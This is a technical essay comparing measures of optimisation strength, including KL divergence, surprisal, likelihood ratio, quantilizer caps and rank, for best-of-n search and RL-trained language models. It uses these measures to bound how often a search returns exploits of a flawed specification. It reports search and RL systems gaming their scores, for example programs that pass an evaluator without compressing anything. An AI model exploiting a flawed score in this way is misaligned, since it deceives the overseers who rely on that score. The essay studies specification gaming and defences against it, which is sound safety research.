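Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the perplexity under Qwen2.5-7B-Base of answers to two randomly chosen AIME problems. The base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning each wrote 16 answers per problem, and OpenAI's o1 wrote 8. The perplexities of the trained model's answers closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. So although training had changed the model's behaviour, the surprisal per token of its answers was within the base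 model's ordinary range, towards the low end.

Yue and colleagues infer that the base model is highly likely to generate such answers. This is too strong if it refers to particular texts. An answer of 1,000 tokens at 0.4 nats each has a surprisal of 400 nats, so nobody will ever see the base model write it by chance. The measurement supports a weaker claim, that the trained model's answers resemble the base model's more predictable ones.

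Two problems is a small sample, but later work supports the result. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled 16 answers for each problem in several benchmarks and found that, as training went on, models increasingly wrote answers with low perplexity under the base model. *SAGE* (2026) repeated the two-problem design with 64 answers from each model. Its training methods, which encourage exploration, produced more answers with high perplexity than standard reinforcement learning did, so the low surprisal seems to depend partly on the training method.

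Yue and colleagues also counted which problems each model could solve at least once in many attempts. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a longer training run on another set of problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. One would expect these results if training concentrates probability on answers that were already fairly probable.

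Replies in 2026 have found exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but the model also lost the ability to solve others, which increasingly offset the gain. An earlier controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), could reconcile the results, because it found real gains only when the base model had seen little of the task and the training problems were just at the edge of its ability.

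*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the dispute to models that use a search tool. Some of the questions required two searches, with the second depending on what the first had found. Given 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. The difference is small, and a model that fails 64 times might still succeed on the next try.

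Zhai and colleagues then measured the surprisal of 200 of the trained model's successful attempts under the base model. Search queries averaged 0.73 nats per token and reasoning averaged 1.12, and they conclude that the novelty lies in the reasoning. However, they did not apply the entropy correction. Reasoning may well be less predictable than search queries in the base model's own attempts too, since a query often repeats names from the question. If so, part of the gap is not due to training. In any case, their explanation of the gains is close to that of Yue and colleagues. They argue that training shifted probability towards strategies the base model already used, favouring those that more often led to a correct answer.

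## Deterministic search: when the two numbers are equal

Suppose that a search always returns the output x. Then Q(x) is 1, and Q is zero for every other output. An output with Q = 0 adds nothing to the sum that defines KL divergence, because q ln q shrinks to zero as q does. Only the term for x remains:

KL(Q‖P) = 1 × ln (1/P(x)) = −ln P(x).

The right-hand side is the surprisal of x, so the two measures are equal for a deterministic search. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) uses this identity to turn a guarantee about an average over many classifiers into a guarantee about a single classifier.

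The identity means that no deterministic procedure can have a low divergence from a base model that spreads its probability widely. The procedure with the lowest divergence always returns the most probable output. For 100 flips of the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, that output is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 35.7 nats. Capping the divergence at 10 nats therefore rules out every deterministic procedure over those flips, including ones that ignore the score.

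### The search's remaining randomness

For a randomised search, we can split the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence:

ln (Q(x)/P(x)) = −ln P(x) − (−ln Q(x)).

Averaged over the search's outputs, the left side is the divergence, the first term on the right is the average surprisal, and the last is the search's own entropy. So

average surprisal = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q).

Entropy is never negative, so the average surprisal is never below the KL divergence. The two are equal only when the search is deterministic.

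In the coin example with best-of-2, both outputs have a surprisal of 0.693 nats and the search has an entropy of 0.562 nats. The difference, 0.131 nats, is the KL divergence found earlier.

With 500-token texts, nearly all the surprisal is entropy. If the score is unrelated to surprisal, best-of-100 returns texts that average 500 nats, of which 3.6 are divergence and 496.4 are entropy. If the score rewards surprisal, the average rises to about 584 nats, but the divergence is still about 3.6. A search can therefore have more varied output than its base model. Here its entropy is about 580 nats, compared with the base model's 500, because its output is spread over improbable texts, which far outnumber probable ones.

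### Restricting the base model to a set

The result given earlier for the threshold search of Beirami and colleagues holds for any set of outputs A, not only for the high-scoring ones. A search that draws from the base model until it gets a member of A makes every member 1/P(A) times as likely, so

KL(Q‖P) = −ln P(A),

whichever member it returns. A deterministic search is the case where A has a single member.

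More generally, a search may return only members of A but prefer some of them to others. Writing P_A for the base model restricted to A, we have P(x) = P(A) × P_A(x) for every member, and therefore

KL(Q‖P) = −ln P(A) + KL(Q‖P_A).

The term −ln P(A) comes from restricting the output to A, and KL(Q‖P_A) comes from changing the relative probabilities of the members of A. Since KL(Q‖P_A) can't be negative, sampling from P_A, the base model restricted to A, is the smallest change in KL divergence that guarantees a member of A.

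Suppose a deterministic search returns a 500-token plan with a surprisal of 500 nats, and the base model proposes the same plan, in some wording, once in a thousand attempts. If A is the set of all those wordings, then 6.9 nats come from the choice of plan and the other 493.1 from the choice of wording.

In the million-plan example, compare a rule that always returns the top-scoring plan with a rule that always returns one particular harmless plan, say the one ranked 500,000th. Both are deterministic, so each has a KL divergence and a surprisal of 13.8 nats. One always returns an exploit and the other never does. Splitting the 13.8 nats does separate them:

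| Rule | Reaching the group (nats) | Singling out one plan within it (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always return the top scorer (group: exploits) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Always return one harmless plan (group: harmless plans) | 0.001 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

But calculating the split requires knowing how much probability the base model gives to exploits and whether the returned plan is one of them, and someone who knew both would not need the divergence.

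### Best-of-n with very many draws

Best-of-n becomes deterministic as n grows. Once the draws almost certainly include the top-scoring output, the search almost always returns it, so the search has hardly any entropy. The divergence levels off near that output's surprisal.

In the two-outcome example of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws come up worse, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Both outputs have a surprisal of ln 2, so

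KL(Q‖P) = ln 2 − H(1/2ⁿ),

where H(p) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This entropy is 0.69 nats for one draw, 0.56 for two and 0.008 for ten. The divergence rises accordingly from 0 to 0.13 to 0.685 nats, and it can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

For the million plans the ceiling is 13.8 nats, and it takes millions of draws to reach it:

| Number of draws (n) | Chance of returning the top plan | Entropy of the search (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
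|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | below 0.001 | 13.8 | 15.1 |

The entropy and the divergence add up to 13.8 in every row, because every plan has that surprisal.

The divergence doesn't always rise smoothly to its ceiling. Beirami and colleagues also consider a base model with five outputs, where the top-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At 100 draws, best-of-n returns the second-best output about 99% of the time. The divergence is 1.4 nats, close to that output's surprisal, and has almost stopped rising. By 100,000 draws, the search nearly always finds the top output, and the divergence is 9.2 nats. If the top output were a rare exploit, a designer who saw the divergence level off at 1.4 nats might wrongly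 conclude that further draws would change nothing.

When several outputs tie for the highest score and the search picks at random among the tied candidates it has drawn, the KL divergence is at most −ln P(A), where A is the set of tied outputs. This is why the divergence stayed below ln 2 with the pass-or-fail scorer discussed earlier.

For long texts, the divergence of best-of-n never comes near its ceiling. A text with a surprisal of 500 nats turns up about once in 10²¹⁷ draws. For any number of draws a computer could make, the divergence is at most tens of nats, while the surprisal of the returned text is in the hundreds.

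### Fixing the random seed

A computer usually generates its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called the seed. Given the same seed, best-of-100 draws the same 100 candidates and returns the same text, provided the software and hardware also behave identically. Best-of-100 with a fixed seed is therefore a deterministic search, and its KL divergence from the base model equals the surprisal of the text it returns, about 500 nats. With a random seed, the divergence is 3.6 nats, even though the search may return the same text.

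Both figures are correct, but they describe different distributions. Let Q_s be the output distribution for the seed s, and Q the average of Q_s over all seeds. For any output x that the seed s can produce,

ln (Q_s(x)/P(x)) = ln (Q_s(x)/Q(x)) + ln (Q(x)/P(x)).

Averaging over seeds and outputs gives

average of KL(Q_s‖P) = I + KL(Q‖P).

I is the mutual information between the seed and the output, which measures how much knowing the seed narrows down the output. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) states the resulting inequality, that I is never larger than the left side, under the name "golden formula". Since each seed determines the output, I equals the entropy H(Q), and the sum is again 500 = 496.4 + 3.6.

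The 496.4 nats reflect which text the seed happened to produce, not selection by score. With n = 1, we draw a single sample from the base model and do no search, but if we fix the seed, this sample also has a divergence of about 500 nats. Since the divergence hardly changes when we remove the search, it can't measure how strongly the search selected by score.

Fixing the seed for the base model too would make P put all its probability on one text, the first of the 100 candidates. The divergence would be zero for the roughly 1% of seeds where that candidate wins, and infinite for the rest.

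Even the 3.6-nat figure assumes that the generator is truly random. If the seed is a 64-bit number, the search can return at most 2⁶⁴ different texts for a given prompt, so its entropy is at most 44.4 nats. With an average surprisal of 500 nats, its divergence from P is then at least 455 nats, even when the seed is random. The same holds for plain sampling with no search. Treating the generator as truly random is still reasonable as long as the choice of seed has nothing to do with the scores.

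The random-seed description is the right one for estimating how often a search will return an exploit. Best-of-100 makes any text at most 100 times as likely as it was, so if exploits have a total base probability of one in a million, at most one run in 10,000 will return one. With a single fixed seed, the search either returns an exploit or doesn't, and a divergence of 500 nats is consistent with either outcome.

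The estimate fails if someone chooses the seed based on its results. Trying 10,000 seeds and keeping the highest-scoring text amounts to best-of-1,000,000, whose divergence is about 12.8 nats. The limit on the exploit rate then rises to 100%, which rules nothing out. An attacker who knows the seed can also try prompts in private until one produces an exploit. The fixed-seed description suits both that attacker and an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure.

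*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post, discusses scoring an outcome by how unlikely one at least as good would be by default. One commenter objects that learning how an optimiser works would then make its results count as less optimised, since they would no longer be surprising. Another replies that the default should describe a world with no optimiser in it, so learning about the optimiser doesn't change it. This is a good reason to keep P fixed whatever anyone learns about the seed, but it doesn't determine which Q to use, and the difference between 3.6 nats and 500 comes from that choice.

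### Choosing a point from a continuous range

Some searches return real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. If the base model spreads its probability smoothly over a range, every exact value has probability zero, so a deterministic choice has infinite surprisal and infinite KL divergence.

If the base model is uniform between 0 and 1, a search that returns a random point from an interval of width 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9 nats. Each further tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 nats, without limit. Rounding the results makes the divergence of a deterministic search finite, but its value then depends on the rounding. The same search has a divergence of about 6.9 nats with three decimal places and 13.8 nats with six.

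Best-of-n still has a finite divergence here for any finite n, since the usual formula is exact. But the divergence grows without bound as n increases, because further draws can always reach a smaller interval at the top.

### One classifier or an average over many

Learning theorists have long studied a similar problem. A training procedure picks one classifier out of many because that classifier makes few errors on a set of examples. Part of this success is luck, so the classifier will probably make more errors on new examples. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") give an upper limit on how many more. They use a prior distribution P over classifiers, and P must be chosen before anyone looks at the examples.

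For a single classifier the argument is short. Let m be the number of examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given classifier's training error understates its true error by more than s is at most e^(−2ms²). Suppose we accept a total failure probability of δ and give each classifier h a share of it, δP(h). Setting e^(−2ms²) equal to that share and solving for s gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

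true error ≤ training error + √[(ln (1/P(h)) + ln (1/δ)) / 2m].

The shares add up to δ, so the bound holds for all classifiers at once, and the procedure may pick any of them after seeing the examples. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) is the surprisal of the chosen classifier under the prior.

With a million equally weighted classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 3.0. The allowance is √(16.8/20,000) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. A classifier with a training error of 5% therefore has a true error of at most 7.9%, with 95% confidence.

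A procedure that picks its classifier at random from a distribution Q has a smaller penalty. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves a theorem due to Olivier Catoni. For errors between 0 and 1 and any positive number λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + λ/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln (1/δ))/λ.

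If Q picks at random from 1,000 of the million classifiers, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, and the allowance falls from 2.9 to 2.2 points with a suitable λ. If Q always picks the same classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). In this case, Alquier recovers the single-classifier bound exactly for a uniform prior.

Sometimes people need a single classifier rather than an average over classifiers. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should get one reproducible answer. A hospital could draw a classifier from Q once and keep it. They restate a 2020 theorem by Rivasplata and others that covers this case. The penalty is ln (Q(h)/P(h)) for the classifier h that was drawn, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws of both the examples and the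 classifier. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) calls guarantees of this type the hardest to obtain.

| What the guarantee covers | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The average over classifiers drawn from Q | KL(Q‖P) |
| One classifier drawn from Q | ln (Q(h)/P(h)) |
| One classifier picked by a deterministic rule | ln (1/P(h)) |

The penalty for one drawn classifier can be far from the average. Suppose Q gives a favourite classifier a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the rest of the million. The average penalty, which is the KL divergence, is then 6.2 nats. The penalty for drawing the favourite is 13.1 nats, and for any other classifier it is −0.7 nats.

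Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, averages the single-classifier bound over Q instead of using a PAC-Bayes theorem. The average of ln (1/P(h)) is KL(Q‖P) + H(Q), so the entropy of a random search loosens the bound. An early PAC-Bayes bound by David McAllester replaces the entropy with ln m + 2, which can be larger. For m = 10,000 examples it is 11.2 nats, while a random pick from 1,000 classifiers has only 6.9 nats of entropy. But McAllester's bound also works for continuous families of classifiers, where the entropy argument fails. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) notes that for models with continuous weights, such as neural networks, one has to randomise the output of training to keep the KL term finite.

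The parallel with search is imperfect because learning theorists can choose their prior. If a rule returns the same classifier for any examples, a theorist can put the whole prior on that classifier, which makes the penalty zero. In the million-plan example, P is the base model, which is the same for every rule. The rule that always returns one harmless plan is therefore 13.8 nats from P, even though it doesn't use the scores.

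### Sampling error and flawed specifications

These theorems concern only sampling error, the gap between the score on a limited set of test cases and the average score over all possible cases. They therefore don't limit the harm from exploits, even with the specification score in place of the training error. For any one classifier the gap is probably small, and it shrinks as the number of test cases grows. With 100 times as many examples, the allowance of 2.9 points falls to 0.29.

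A flaw in the specification is a gap between that average score and what the designer wanted, and adding test cases doesn't change it. In the cache-compression search by Poudel and colleagues, two programs that discarded nothing scored 95.6 because the evaluator never checked the length of the list they returned. More tasks would have measured the inflated score more precisely. The score misleads about such a program with probability 1, however large m is, so the proof step that uses e^(−2ms²) fails.

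The theorems could help if flaws behaved more like noise. For example, a designer might give each plan the average score from many independently built reward models. The reward models would then correspond to the examples in the theorems, and a plan that exploited the quirks of only a few of them would gain little. But reward models trained on similar data may well share blind spots, and averaging any number of them would still overrate a plan that exploited a shared blind spot.

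## Likelihood ratio and rank by score: two measures between them

KL divergence averages over every output a search might return, while surprisal ignores the search altogether. The likelihood ratio

Q(x)/P(x)

takes both distributions into account but describes a single output. It is how many times likelier the search makes x than the base model does.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) measures how much evidence x provides that a search took place. Suppose an auditor gives even odds that a plan came from a search rather than straight from the base model. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the plan multiplies those odds by Q(x)/P(x). A ratio of 20 makes the odds 20 to 1 in favor of a search, and a ratio of 1/20 makes them 20 to 1 against. On a logarithmic scale, the plan adds ln(Q(x)/P(x)) nats of evidence. KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the search's outputs.

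Single outputs can be far from that average. If a plan scores above a fraction u of the base model's outputs, best-of-n gives it a ratio of about n uⁿ⁻¹, the density used earlier to derive the KL formula. For best-of-100, the top plan has a ratio of about 100, or 4.6 nats. Only plans in the top 4.5% have ratios above 1. A plan with a median score has a ratio of about 10⁻²⁸, so we can safely conclude that it didn't come from best-of-100.

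### A cap on the ratio is a cap on harm

If the likelihood ratio never exceeds M, the search can multiply the average harm by at most M. Let h(x) be the harm that output x does, on any scale that never goes below zero, and let c be the average harm under the base model. The average under the search is

Σ Q(x) h(x) = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × h(x) ≤ M Σ P(x) h(x) = Mc.

Setting h to 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else shows that the search returns exploits at most M times as often as the base model does.

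For best-of-n, M is n. The search can return x only if at least one of its n draws is x, which has probability at most nP(x). This bound holds for any scorer, however inaccurate.

In the million-plan example, the base model produces an exploit 0.1% of the time, so best-of-100 returns one at most 10% of the time. The true rate is 9.5%, and the KL limit was 62%. The ratio between the two limits grows as exploits become rarer. If an exploit had a base probability of one in a trillion, best-of-100 would return one at most once in ten billion runs, while the KL limit would allow 16%. A designer who accepts exploits in 1% of results can use best-of-10, whereas the KL limit ruled out even best-of-2.

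The 10% cap is close to the true rate because the exploits in this example are also the top scorers, and best-of-100 makes each of them between 90 and 100 times as likely. If they had ordinary scores, the true rate would be much lower, but the cap would still be 10%. The cap also stops being useful as n approaches 1/c. At 1,000 draws, the cap is 100% and the true rate is 63%.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a search with such a cap built in, called a quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a system that pursues its task of winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer keeps only the top-scoring fraction q of the base model's outputs and picks one at random, in proportion to its base probability. Each output it keeps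 becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base model, so M = 1/q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) covers the case where one output straddles the cut-off. That output gets only the probability left after the outputs above it have received their share, so its ratio is at most 1/q. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the base model. As q approaches zero, it becomes a search that always returns the top-scoring output. For values of q in between, it matches the threshold search of Beirami and colleagues, with a KL divergence of ln(1/q).

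The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains three results from Taylor's paper, including the one just derived, that average harm is at most c/q.

If average harm under the base distribution is c, a search whose largest likelihood ratio is M cannot be guaranteed to do less than Mc harm on average. Suppose the output x with that ratio does all the harm. It must then do c/P(x) harm each time it appears, where P(x) is its base probability. The search returns x with probability M × P(x), so its average harm is exactly Mc.

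For a given cap M, quantilizing gives the highest average score. No output may have a probability above M × P(x), so the best search assigns each output that maximum, starting with the top-scoring one, until the probabilities add up to 1. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% both cap the likelihood ratio at 100. On average, the quantilizer's outputs score above 99.5% of the base model's, and those of best-of-100 score above 99.0%. In the million-plan example, the quantilizer also returns exploits slightly more often than best-of-100 does. Exactly 10% of its outputs are exploits, because 1,000 of the top 10,000 plans are exploits.

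A deterministic search has a ratio of 1/P(x), which is a million in this example, so the cap gives the designer no information. Adding a penalty for improbable outputs to the score does not solve this. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximises a mixture of the score and the log probability still tends to settle on one fixed action. That action may be more ordinary than before, but it still gets all the probability, and it may be the harmful one.

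If score and harm are in the same units, the guaranteed result is the quantilizer's average score minus the possible harm, c/q. Halving q doubles that harm, so it is worthwhile only if the average score rises by more than the extra harm. If most outputs have similar scores, the base model is the better choice. Quantilizing works best when some fairly common outputs score much better than the rest.

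### When the cap fails

The proof works only if harm is never negative. Suppose that one plan in a thousand loses a million dollars, another one in a thousand gains a million, and the score reflects neither. The base model's average loss is zero, so the bound, M times that average, is also zero. But if the losing plans have the top scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will lose a million dollars every time. The designer therefore has to calculate c from the losses alone.

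Carey proves a general version of this. If the part of an output's value that the score leaves out can be arbitrarily good or bad, and the designer knows only its average under the base model, then copying the base model is the only strategy with any guarantee. If losses are bounded but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base model or always taking the highest-scoring output, never from a strategy in between.

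The cap also assumes that c stays fixed. A reader of *when to use quantilization* suggested applying the idea to teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The reply was that picking at random from the teachers above a threshold works if the pool contains a fixed amount of "counterfeit performance", but that teachers who respond to the incentive might all exploit the test as far as they can. Similarly, training a base model further on a flawed score may raise its exploit rate, and a cap based on the old rate would then no longer apply.

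Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with flawed scores. In a game where a car has to climb out of a valley, the score rewarded being far to the right. In another task, it rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third task was a pinball game, the only one that met the conditions of the theorem. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks. The quantilizers did better on the true objective, but the only one that clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations was the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. They were neural networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

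### The coverage profile

A cap on the largest ratio depends entirely on the worst output, even if the search almost never returns it. The coverage profile instead records how often large ratios occur. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it, for each number N, as

Cov_N(Q‖P) = the probability that an output drawn from Q has Q(x)/P(x) ≥ N.

Taken over all N, this gives the whole distribution of the log ratio, whereas KL divergence gives only the mean. It also gives a more flexible limit on exploits. Outputs with ratios below N contribute at most N times the base exploit rate ε, and all the others together make up no more than Cov_N of the results. So for any N,

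exploit rate ≤ Nε + Cov_N(Q‖P).

Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/(ln N − 1 + 1/N). At a divergence of 3.6 nats, therefore, at most about two thirds of the outputs can have ratios of 620 or more. The rigged search described earlier is close to this limit, since 62% of its outputs have a ratio of 620. Best-of-100 has the same divergence, but its ratios never exceed 100.

Chen and colleagues developed the coverage profile to study whether best-of-N finds good answers. Here Q is a distribution of good answers and P is the language model that best-of-N samples from. If a good answer's ratio is far above N, N draws will probably miss it. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov₁₀₀ is at most one half, about 920 draws are enough to bring best-of-N's success rate within Cov₁₀₀ plus one percentage point of Q's. They also prove that for any N, there is some pass-or-fail task on which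 best-of-N's success rate falls short of Q's by at least half of Cov_2N.

They also tested whether coverage predicts success better than KL divergence by training a small transformer to find paths through networks of numbered points. Each network had four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. In 90% of the networks a hidden rule determined the correct path, and in the other 10% the opposite rule did. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

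During this training, the model's KL divergence from the correct answers fell steadily, while its coverage improved at first and then got worse. The two measures were about equally good at predicting how often the model would find the correct path within N attempts when N was small, but coverage was the better predictor when N was large.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that at first the model gives a probability of one half to each rule's path, and later gives 0.9 to the common rule's path and 0.1 to the other's:

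| | Even split | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Correct answers with a ratio of at least 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Success in 1 attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success within 10 attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The later model is better on a single attempt and has a lower divergence, but it assigns less probability to the rarer networks, which makes it worse over ten attempts. Chen and colleagues designed the task to create this conflict, so their result shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do in ordinary training.

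A second experiment varied the length of the paths. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage did not change. The cause was the roughly 5% of networks that were too hard to learn. These hard networks had 16 valid paths when there were 8 intermediate layers and 4,096 when there were 24. If the model guesses evenly among the valid paths, the log ratio of the correct path rises from 2.8 to 8.3 nats, which raises the mean. But the share of networks with a large ratio stays at about 5%.

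### A penalty that produces a quantilizer

Sriraman and Block work with a close relative of the coverage profile, which counts only the probability in excess of the cap:

E_M(Q‖P) = Σ max(Q(x) − M × P(x), 0).

E_M is never larger than Cov_M, and the exploit rate is at most Mε + E_M. For the rigged search with M = 100, Mε is 0.10 and E_M is 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52, so the limit is 62%, which equals the true rate. The coverage profile gives a looser limit of 72%.

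Sriraman and Block ask which search has the highest average score after subtracting a penalty proportional to E_M. When the penalty is strong enough, the best search samples from the top 1/M of the base model's outputs, ranked by score. This is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M.

One can approximate this search by drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the best N/M, rounded up. Each candidate then has at most an M/N chance of being returned, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds M, however large N is. In the million-plan example, with M = 100 and 10,000 candidates, this search returns an exploit about 10% of the time, while best-of-10,000 returns one over 99.9% of the time.

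Their guarantees concern the win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the base model. For best-of-N, the possible loss grows with N times the rate at which the reward model misjudges pairs of ordinary answers. For the capped version, M replaces N in that term, so drawing more candidates no longer increases the risk. They also prove that in the worst case no other way of drawing and scoring candidates does much better than a well-tuned best-of-N. The capped version still needs a good choice of M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual method where people don't need protection against drawing too many candidates.

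The win rate doesn't measure how much worse an answer is than the base model's. A slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one each count as one lost comparison. The simple bound Mc is better for a designer who worries about rare disasters, because h can be set as high as a disaster's severity warrants.

### Q(x) is usually unknown

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often the search would return x. In program evolution, this would mean adding up the probabilities of every sequence of edits and selections that could end in x, which nobody can do. Chen and colleagues similarly say that, in their setting, neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can generally be estimated, because both depend on the unknown distribution behind the training data.

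The likelihood ratio is easier to calculate for models trained by reinforcement learning, because software can compute a text's probability under both the trained model and the base model. Small changes per token compound quickly, so if training made each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the text's ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. But measuring the ratio for some texts doesn't establish a maximum, since an unmeasured text may have a far larger ratio.

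Best-of-n and quantilizers cap the likelihood ratio by construction, so a designer can rely on the cap without calculating the ratio for any output. An auditor who receives a plan from an unknown search knows neither the ratio nor a cap on it.

### Rank by score

Rank by score is available even when Q is unknown. It is minus the logarithm of the base model's chance of scoring at least as high as the returned output:

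rank(x) = −ln P(score ≥ score of x).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed this measure in 2008 under the name "optimization power". In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he counts the possible outcomes that an agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If some outcomes are more probable than others, he weights them by probability. An outcome that only one in a million would match or beat has about 20 bits of optimisation, or 13.8 nats.

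In the million-plan example, the top plan has a rank of 13.8 nats, the 1,000th has 6.9 and the median plan has 0.7. Every exploit has a rank of at least 6.9 nats and every other plan has less, whereas surprisal was the same for every plan. Rank separates the exploits from the other plans perfectly only because the example puts all the exploits at the top.

The rank of an output x is never larger than its surprisal, because the outputs that score at least as high as x include x itself. For long texts, the rank is much smaller. A 500-token text that wins best-of-100 has a surprisal of about 500 nats and a rank of about 5. Rank equals the KL divergence of the threshold search that accepts any output scoring at least as high as x. As shown earlier, no other search that guarantees a score that high has a lower divergence.

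Estimating a rank takes only samples and a scorer. If 50 of 10,000 fresh outputs score at least as high as x, its rank is about 5.3 nats. If none do, we can say with 95% confidence that the rank is above 8.1 nats, but not how far above.

Rank uses only the order of the scores. The top plan has a rank of 13.8 nats whether it beats the next plan narrowly or by a factor of a thousand. Rank does not measure the size of that gap, though a large gap may be a warning sign when the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors.

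### The average rank under best-of-n

If scores vary continuously, a single draw from the base model has rank above s with probability e⁻ˢ. Best-of-n returns the highest-ranked of n such draws.

The average of the highest rank is the same as the answer to a question about light bulbs. Suppose that n bulbs burn out at random, with an average life of one year, and that an old bulb is no likelier to fail soon than a new one. How long does the last bulb survive? With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n years on average. The remaining n − 1 bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) years, and so on until the last bulb, which takes one more year. The average rank is therefore

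1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

| Number of draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Largest log ratio, ln n (nats) | Average rank (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

The average rank is 1 nat even without a search, because a random draw scores above some of the other outputs by luck. It stays above the KL divergence because a lucky draw can have any rank, while best-of-100 can make an output at most 100 times as likely, no matter how high it scores.

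A single rank gives only a rough idea of how many draws the search made. For best-of-100, the rank has a standard deviation of 1.3 nats, and raising the average rank by that much takes nearly four times as many draws.

### What more search changes

Best-of-n chooses by score alone. If several outputs have the same score and the search breaks ties at random, it multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. Call this factor g. It depends on the score and on n, but not on whether an output is an exploit. Among the returned outputs with a given score, the share of exploits is

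(g × base probability of exploits with that score) / (g × base probability of all outputs with that score).

The factor g cancels, which leaves the share of exploits among the base model's outputs with that score. So once we know the score, the chance that the output is an exploit doesn't depend on n.

More search increases the exploit rate only by returning higher scores more often, and only if exploits are more common among higher scores. In the million-plan example, the plan ranked 500th is an exploit whether it came from 10 draws or 10,000. The same reasoning applies to quantilizers and soft best-of-n. It doesn't apply to evolutionary searches, where earlier winners influence which programs the model writes later, or to searches that break ties by another feature, such as length.

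If an auditor already knows the score of a plan from best-of-n, the rank, the number of draws and the likelihood ratio give no further information about whether the plan is an exploit. It would be useful to know what share of the base model's outputs at that score are exploits. The auditor could estimate this by inspecting ordinary outputs with about the same score, provided that the score isn't too rare and the inspectors can recognise an exploit.

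### A pass/fail specification

Consider a specification that a program either passes or fails. The base model writes an honest program that passes 1% of the time, and an exploit that passes 0.1% of the time. In total, 1.1% of its programs pass, and 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, of those are exploits. If best-of-n picks at random among the candidates that pass, its results are:

| Number of draws (n) | Returns a passing program | Returns an exploit | Exploits among passing programs |
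|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 66.9% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

As the number of draws grows, the exploit rate levels off at 9.1%, because exploits here only tie with the honest programs. In the million-plan example, the exploits outscored everything else, so the rate approached 100%.

Every passing program has the same rank, −ln 0.011 ≈ 4.5 nats, so rank does not distinguish an exploit from an honest solution. Neither does the likelihood ratio, which approaches 91 for every passing program as the number of draws grows. The ratio does give the correct limit on the exploit rate, 91 × 0.1% = 9.1%.

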